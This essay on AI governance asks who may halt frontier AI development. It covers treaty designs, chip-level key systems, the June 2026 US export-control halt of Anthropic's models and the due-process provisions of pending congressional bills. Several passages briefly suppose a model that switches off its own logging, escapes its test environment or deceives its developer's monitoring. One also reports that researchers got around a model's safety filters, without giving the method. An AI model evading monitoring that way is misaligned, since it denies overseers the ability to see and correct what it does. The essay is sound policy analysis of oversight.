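Most recent experiments with public deliberation on AI have been closer to Facebook's model, in which the company keeps control, than to Cambridge's. Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticised them in a speech in Brussels. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that she objected to company control, as Cohen and Suzor do, and said that some processes took place only online, used narrow samples or filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be genuine oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

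She considered these experiments important building blocks, but incomplete on their own. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, are more hopeful. They argue that companies know the facts better than governments and can act faster, that governments may themselves be undemocratic, and that governments could later adopt a process tested in industry. They also think a public scale makes it easier to catch a company that claims to be more democratic than it is.

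Facebook's record weakens the building-block argument, which would be convincing if companies tended to move up the scale as they gained experience. Facebook moved down it when, after three years, it abolished a system that could at least in theory have bound the company. Meta's later community forums on AI have only informed its decisions. Company-run assemblies have so far produced practical knowledge, such as how to recruit participants and brief them on AI. A legislature could use that knowledge to set up a publicly funded assembly with legal powers that convened automatically after a failed test. It would have to do so before the failure, because recruiting an assembly from scratch takes time.

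### One laboratory for the world

An assembly of this kind would have authority only in the jurisdiction that created it. Governments can extend a halt abroad by agreement, and several groups have designed institutions to do this. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's definition of a frontier developer, and would require cloud providers to block them.

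Under the proposal, any state could join, though powerful countries such as the United States and China might lead. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, but for security reasons only some would take part in the most sensitive research. Non-members would be unable to buy advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a "kill switch", a system through which officials could quickly stop a training run or withdraw a released model. Governments would hold regular drills, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills are a sensible idea because they could reveal gaps, such as officials not knowing whom to call, before an emergency. A companion draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), covers the moratorium itself.

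Neither description of MAGIC gives a voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues write that small states could meaningfully influence the direction of AI, but do not say whether such a state would have one vote in a hundred or a veto. MAGIC would also develop frontier AI itself while stopping everyone else from doing so. It is supposed to stop building whenever it cannot prove that a system is safe. But if one of its own models switched off its logging, MAGIC would decide whether to continue, and no outside body could overrule it.

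### Two governments with a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids that problem by proposing that nobody build frontier models for now. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones alone. It also restricts research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that such methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, which would soon make a limit on computing alone useless.

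Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it by consensus, and at first only the United States and China would have seats. A technical body under the Council would monitor approved runs and could order a pause if a model showed worrying behaviour. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

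A run that needs approval cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors are both at the site and agree in writing, so either country can block it. Stopping a run already under way could be harder, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which as the draft is written seem to include orders to pause. China could then lift a pause on a Chinese run, and the United States could lift one on an American run.

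The same weakness affects inspections. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. It could probably also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The voting procedure therefore checks mainly the weaker members. The two powers are restrained by each other's intelligence services and by the knowledge that the agreement would collapse if either were caught breaking it. This arrangement may be realistic, since Scher and colleagues doubt that either country would accept less than a veto.

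Those members could report suspicions, request inspections and attend some discussions by invitation, without a vote. States that refused to join could not obtain AI chips and could face sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, and the Council would review each one afterwards. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government that wanted a large model for weather forecasting would have to get permission or prove otherwise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for any of this in 2025, and they offer their figures as guesses.

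### Votes in proportion to investment

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes an international AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites (described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would ban frontier training runs outside it.

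The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Other states, including China, and large companies could buy in later. A country's votes would depend on its investment, and companies would have no votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Ten per cent would go to countries that kept to the limits, whether or not they joined, and the rest would be for sale.

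Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Four of the nine founders could therefore block a release. Forethought's reasoning is that other countries can get most of the benefit of an international project from real influence over a small number of decisions.

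The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Without it, the United States could make even the major decisions by itself if companies bought all the shares on sale. Only 77 per cent of shares would then carry votes, so the American 52 per cent would hold 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds.

Stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could presumably order a halt alone, and the other members could not outvote it if it wanted to continue. To guard against this, MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country, even those with a tiny share of the votes such as New Zealand, access to kill switches for the project's data centres.

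| | MAGIC | Scher and colleagues' agreement | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all states | Open to all states, with the US and China on the Council | Nine founders, and others who buy shares |
| Voting rule | Not specified | Consensus of the Council | Votes by investment, with a higher bar for major decisions |
| Power to halt | A ban on large runs elsewhere, and a kill switch | A ban on large runs, approval by both powers for medium ones, and orders to pause | A simple majority, or any founder's kill switch |
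| States that refuse to join | No AI chips, and possible sanctions | No AI chips, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Benefits if they respect the limit, exclusion from AI trade if they do not |

MacAskill's proposal treats outsiders the most mildly. A country that attacked no member and trained no model with more than 10^27 operations without permission would get access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. His project is also the least like a halt, because it would fund training runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this could bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. He admits that many of the details are probably wrong.

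### Holding the keys

A kill switch in every founder's hands is a simple version of an arrangement in which states can stop one another's hardware without winning a vote. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more elaborate one, for chips that nobody has yet built. It would work like this:

1. Each AI chip carries a tamper-resistant processor that checks every job against a set of rules.
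2. The chip accepts new rules only if all the participating powers have signed them with secret cryptographic keys.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months.
4. If no properly signed replacement or extension arrives, the chip locks, or allows only small, harmless jobs.

Suppose the United States, China and a European bloc each hold a key, and extending the old rules takes all three signatures. If China refuses to sign, every chip in the system stops when the rules expire, including China's own. Each holder has a veto over everyone's computing because the chips stop by default and nobody can forge the missing signature.

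Aarne and Petrie see this veto as a danger as well as a safeguard. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals with nothing. They therefore suggest that extending existing rules should take fewer signatures than changing them. With three holders, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Main danger |
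|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one holder | One state can hold the others hostage |
| Two | Any two holders | Two states can make demands of the third |
| One | Only all three together | A state that has agreed to stricter rules may secretly extend the old ones for itself |

In every row, stricter rules still need all three signatures, so the holder least worried about AI decides how strict they can become. A majority vote would solve that problem, but a majority could also write rules that slowed only the chips one country used. Large states would probably insist on enough votes to block anything, and each of them would be back to holding a veto. (Smaller states might share a key as a bloc.)

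Almost the same hardware could also support the opposite arrangement, in which a chip runs as long as any one of several governments licenses it and stops only if all of them refuse.

Keys may also act too slowly to stop a run. If the current rules have three months left and the invented developer's run has two, the run will finish before any refusal takes effect. Rules that expired after one week would make a halt much faster, but every key holder would then have fifty-two chances a year to threaten one. The system also would not cover the many chips already in use, which contain no such processor. A key gives a government the power to stop a run abroad, but an agreement would still have to say when the government may use that power.

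### How an agreement ends

States will hesitate to accept any of these arrangements without knowing how they can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none listed conditions that would show its purpose had been met. Their terms for leaving mostly covered states that wanted to withdraw early. Finke assumes an agreement in which China and NATO members limit the computing power used in training without shared keys, so the main penalty for cheating is damage to a country's reputation.

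He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The parties have to agree to an extension, so the restrictions appear to lapse if they don't. A single government that wants to resume large training runs would then only have to reject every proposal and wait. Scher and colleagues would instead keep their limits in place by default, potentially for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control, and either Council member could refuse to loosen them. Finke mentions that a subset of the parties could be enough to approve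 the next phase, which would make deadlock less likely under either default.

Good conditions for ending an agreement are hard to write because those that best reflect the danger tend to be the hardest to verify. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion. A record free of accidents is weak evidence about models the agreement has prevented anyone from building, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Ending the limits only when a particular country joins a global project would let that country decide when they end.

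Under Finke's plan, a state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Only 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave the clause out, because states have abused such clauses or argued over them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still dispute the withdrawal's validity. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause.

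Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause if all the parties consent, if they meant to allow withdrawal, or if the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. In rare cases, it can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

With shared keys, a government could renounce the treaty, but its chips would still need the other key holders' signatures until it had built or bought chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage, because the others would have time to react. They still suspect that an agreement based only on inspection might be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could resume its own training at once, so the cheater would gain less.

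### What governments can consent to

A treaty gives a halt a clear source of legal authority. Each government consents under its own constitution, and its legislature or officials then order the developers within its territory to stop. Developers need not agree to the treaty, just as factories need not agree to a treaty on pollution, and a developer cannot cancel the order by leaving a contract or dissolving a committee. The order's authority ultimately rests, as it does for domestic law, on what each country's officials accept as valid.

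Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members can still refuse to sell chips to such a state, since each country may generally decide what it exports, but bombing its data centre needs a justification outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. A promise among the members not to retaliate cannot waive the rights of a country that never signed.

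Some states would sign only because they could not get chips otherwise. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force, but it has no such rule for economic pressure. These states' signatures would therefore be legally valid, but they would be weak evidence of what their people want, because refusing would mean losing access to modern computing.

In many cases, a government's consent also doesn't adequately represent its people's consent. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the leaders who would hold their country's veto. Citizens of smaller members would be bound by a Council on which nobody represented them. Roughly one person in five lives in the United States or China, and about one in eleven lives in MacAskill's nine founding countries. MacAskill calls his list unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only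 feasible alternative to control by a single country. The decision might affect everyone else too, which under the affected principle gives them a claim to be heard that no treaty among nine governments can satisfy.

The consent of a treaty's member states does least to justify a decision to resume development, just as developers' consent does when they agree a pause among themselves. A treaty could therefore let a few powerful states begin a halt but require a much wider group of states to approve ending it.

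## Government orders to halt and the developer's right to contest them

Under a treaty, each government orders its own developers to stop. In June 2026 the United States government halted two of Anthropic's models without a treaty, a new statute or a vote. The company obeyed the same day, but it had no regular procedure for disputing the order.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but Fable's filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method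 gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown security holes and write code to exploit them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which relayed NBC News reporting. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions".

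The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", and Perez notes that officials pointed to the bypass but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched rules on transferring technology to cover using a model.

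Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The last point is weak, since a safety order issued only after harm has occurred comes too late. The company's better argument was that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Without published reasons, no other developer could tell whether its own models met the standard.

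It would have been difficult for Anthropic to challenge the order in court. If the letter was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as such letters normally are, the usual law on court review of agency decisions did not apply, because Congress exempted decisions made under that Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional.

The government first let trusted partners use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the bypass. The government's reason for waiting is less clear. RedState reported an official's view that the models should stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take several weeks. Lutnick instead cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands,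 in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The difference mattered because Anthropic could build a better filter but could not secure the government's computers.

### A request and an executive order

OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, under protest, and released it in early July. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models and may not have felt very free to. A request also gives a developer less to contest than an order does, because it has no expiry date and requires no official to make a finding.

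President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order told agencies to strengthen cybersecurity with advanced AI and set up a voluntary framework for companies to work with the government before releasing a model. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not name anyone who may halt a developer, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

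Perez concludes that the order gave no legal basis for the June letter. It did not forbid the letter either, since declining to create one power leaves existing powers under other laws unchanged. The president also could not have created a general power to halt developers just by signing an order. In 1952, President Truman told his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills so that they would keep running through a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

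### Stop buttons without instructions

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments showed that other countries have not solved the problem. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez complains that such provisions rarely settle who may stop a system and when, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

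He compares this with an escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing the red button, because the danger is usually plain and stopping is usually safe. But in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. If a button that anyone may press can go unused for that long, a power to halt a developer needs a named person with a duty to consider using it.

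Besides the missing restart conditions, none of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve. The June order needed coordination even though it covered only one company's models, because Amazon also had to cut off access. A developer that wipes the model or its logs while shutting down may destroy the only evidence of whether the halt was justified.

### Who would decide under the 2026 bills

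Several proposals in Congress would replace this improvisation, but none was law by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) treat three as serious in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she has revised since July; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the Sanders-Casar bill, whose polling was discussed earlier, and the draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

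| Proposal | Who decides | What has to be shown | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar | Congress, for the whole industry | Nothing about any particular company | Advanced development stays paused until a regulator sets safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | A provisional order can stop work for up to 45 days |
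| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | That the model deserves approval | The developer cannot release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | That the model is unacceptably dangerous | Evaluators test the model before anyone uses it, inside the company or outside |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available unless the court orders otherwise |

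The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in whom delay disadvantages. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator decides, so the developer has to press for a decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until a court rules, so the government has to press for one. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

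The choice of department also matters. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would give the power to the Homeland Security Department, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Homeland Security's job is protection, whereas Commerce also promotes American business and might hesitate to stop a leading exporter.

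Politico published Anthropic's draft in October, and safety advocates attacked it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

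In the terms of the panel's formula, the draft lists *C*, the cost of a needless halt, but leaves out *L*, the loss from a missed danger. A judge would still consider catastrophic harm when deciding whether a risk exists, so the omission is less complete than Calvin suggests. But a judge who found such a risk would then have only reasons against acting on it. Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious executive. That motive is understandable after June, but it is a poor basis for a law that has to cover every developer.

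### Contesting an order under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how a dispute might run:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
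2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and decide, must hand over all the information behind the order, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the halt going, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. This lasts ninety days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
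5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The halt continues during the case unless the court suspends it.

The bill also includes the restart condition that Perez found missing elsewhere. Each order states criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk is no longer imminent. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has fourteen days to answer. The Secretary can immediately refuse repeated applications that contain no new facts, which guards against a developer reapplying until it gets approval.

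The developer's right to contest a halt is weakest when the order is provisional. No court may review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under it, is unconstitutional. A halt as long as the one in June, which lasted nineteen days, could end before the department had to decide anything at a hearing. If no final order followed, no court would ever rule on whether the evidence had justified the halt. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but nineteen days is still a long time for a company to be off the market when it can challenge the evidence only before the department that stopped it.

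The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is also looser than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years before any harm is close, so a Secretary could argue that almost any capable model qualifies today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by requiring that the harm be near.

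In the panel's case, the model switched off its own logging during a routine task. The bill counts deceiving a developer's monitoring as a "critical safety incident" if the test was not designed to provoke it and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. To issue an order after such an incident, the Secretary would still have to explain how, and how soon, a model that hides its actions might cause deaths or damage on the scale the bill describes.

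Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to respond to the June letter, but whether it applies depends on the reason the government gives. An official could argue that it does not apply by citing the danger of a model reaching foreign spies, a reason that Lutnick's talk of diversion might support.

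A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. If the panel's developer ignored an order for the two months left in its run, the fines could reach about $600 million, which a company expecting billions from the model might choose to pay. Wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison, which is harder to treat as a business expense. An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs or weights, so the developer could not continue the project under a new name.

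### A hearing before or after the halt

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's or company's property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and how much the chance of a mistake would fall with more procedure. A halted developer has a great deal at stake, and mistakes are likely because the science is unsettled. In an emergency the government's interest may be even greater, which is a reason to postpone the hearing until the model has stopped, but not to refuse one.

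Courts have long accepted this order of events. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry it judged unfit to eat without hearing the owner first, because the owner could sue afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer parallel to halting a training run. The Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors order a mine to stop work immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The law gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief, and the order lapsed after thirty days unless they held a public hearing near the mine. The FRONTIER Act's quickest guaranteed answer takes fourteen days. Five days seems enough to decide whether a halt should continue until the full hearing, even though a model may be harder to judge than a mine, because the department will already have studied the model in order to halt it.

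Giving the developer notice is worthwhile even when time is short, because it knows its own system and may be able to fix the fault or withdraw the model voluntarily before officials finish drafting an order. The notice may have to be only a few hours if the model is already attacking other systems or the developer might copy the weights to another country. Giving written reasons adds little delay, and an official who cannot write a page explaining the danger is probably not ready to stop a company's work.

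The reviewer does not have to be a judge. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court held that one agency may both investigate a case and decide it, so the FRONTIER Act's hearing officer, whom the Secretary appoints, would probably be lawful. But the officer would be reviewing a superior's decision, perhaps one the Secretary had defended in public. A standing panel with fixed terms, like the independent body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would have more credibility with developers and with anyone who suspected the Secretary of favouring one of them.

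Restart conditions are hardest to write on the first day, when the cause of the fault may still be unknown. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had new training for their pilots. No official could have listed those changes in the original order. An emergency order against a developer could instead set a deadline, perhaps two weeks away, for the regulator to say what it wants fixed.

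Procedures that treat the developer fairly do not cover the people a dangerous model might harm. The FRONTIER Act's rules on review apply to orders the Secretary has issued, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) American courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to act. The Secretary could therefore lose in court for wrongly halting a model, but would probably never have to defend ignoring a clear warning. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring the Secretary to respond in writing, within a fixed time, whenever an independent evaluator asks for a halt.

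### Evidence the developer cannot see

Governments often have good reason to keep evidence about AI secret from the public, but the same reason may not apply to the developer. Publishing the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards would have helped attackers, but Anthropic needed to know the method to block it. In cases like this, officials can give the developer the full evidence and publish a summary.

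Orders based on intelligence reports are harder to contest. Suppose the government learns from a spy that a foreign agency has found a way into a developer's systems, and telling the developer how it knows would expose the spy. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed an order requiring a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The same right would help a developer only if the unclassified evidence contained enough to answer.

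Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the side that cannot see it. After reading it, they can hardly speak to the person they represent, so they may not know which points to challenge. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough to give their advocate useful instructions. A frontier developer is in a better position than most suspects, because the government could give security clearance to a few of the developer's engineers so they can read the evidence.

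The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order once a hearing begins, and that provision makes no exception for classified material. This is generous, but it may tempt officials to rely on a weaker case that they can disclose, or to act under export law instead. It would be more realistic to promise the developer a security-cleared advocate and a judge who can read all the evidence. Time limits matter most when the developer cannot test the evidence itself, because it can at least insist that officials look at it again.

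### What a legislature can authorise

A national legislature can supply the authority that most other ways of halting a developer lack. It can create a panel and protect its members, exempt a joint pause from antitrust law, order developers to obey a treaty, or call an advisory vote. Unlike a state's voters, it can bind the whole country, and no developer can cancel its laws. In June, Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

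One objection is that Congress is slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, thought it fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and a bill that does pass would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

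Congress is too slow to vote on each halt, but it can create the power once, before an emergency, and let an official use it within hours. The SAFE AI Act draft takes this approach. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take eighteen months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. During that time, the Secretary could halt developers but would have few settled standards for doing so, which is uncomfortably close to the position in June. Congress could write a short list of temporary triggers into the statute, such as a model escaping its test environment or disabling its own monitoring, to apply until the regulator finished its rules.

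Capture is a more serious worry. Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. But critics found the draft's faults within days of its becoming public, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Outsiders had no such chance to correct the June letter. A Secretary who answers only to the president can also favour a company by not acting. Company money can influence legislators too, and Anthropic's draft became public only through a leak, but a bill has to become public before it can bind anyone.

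The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier framework from the same sponsors the best yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. That protects people if the federal regulator is weak, but it could expose a developer to federal and state orders at once. In November California published recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. A developer might satisfy the federal regulator that its model was safe and still be halted by California, so the two governments would do well to agree on shared tests, even if each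 makes its own decision.

Congress cannot order a developer in China to stop; that would require a treaty. Its orders to American developers also affect people abroad, as Fable's users in every other country found in June. These people cannot vote for Congress, and under the bills' procedures it is the developer that contests a halt. A statute could let them send evidence to the regulator before it renews a halt, when the emergency has passed and the regulator has time to read it.
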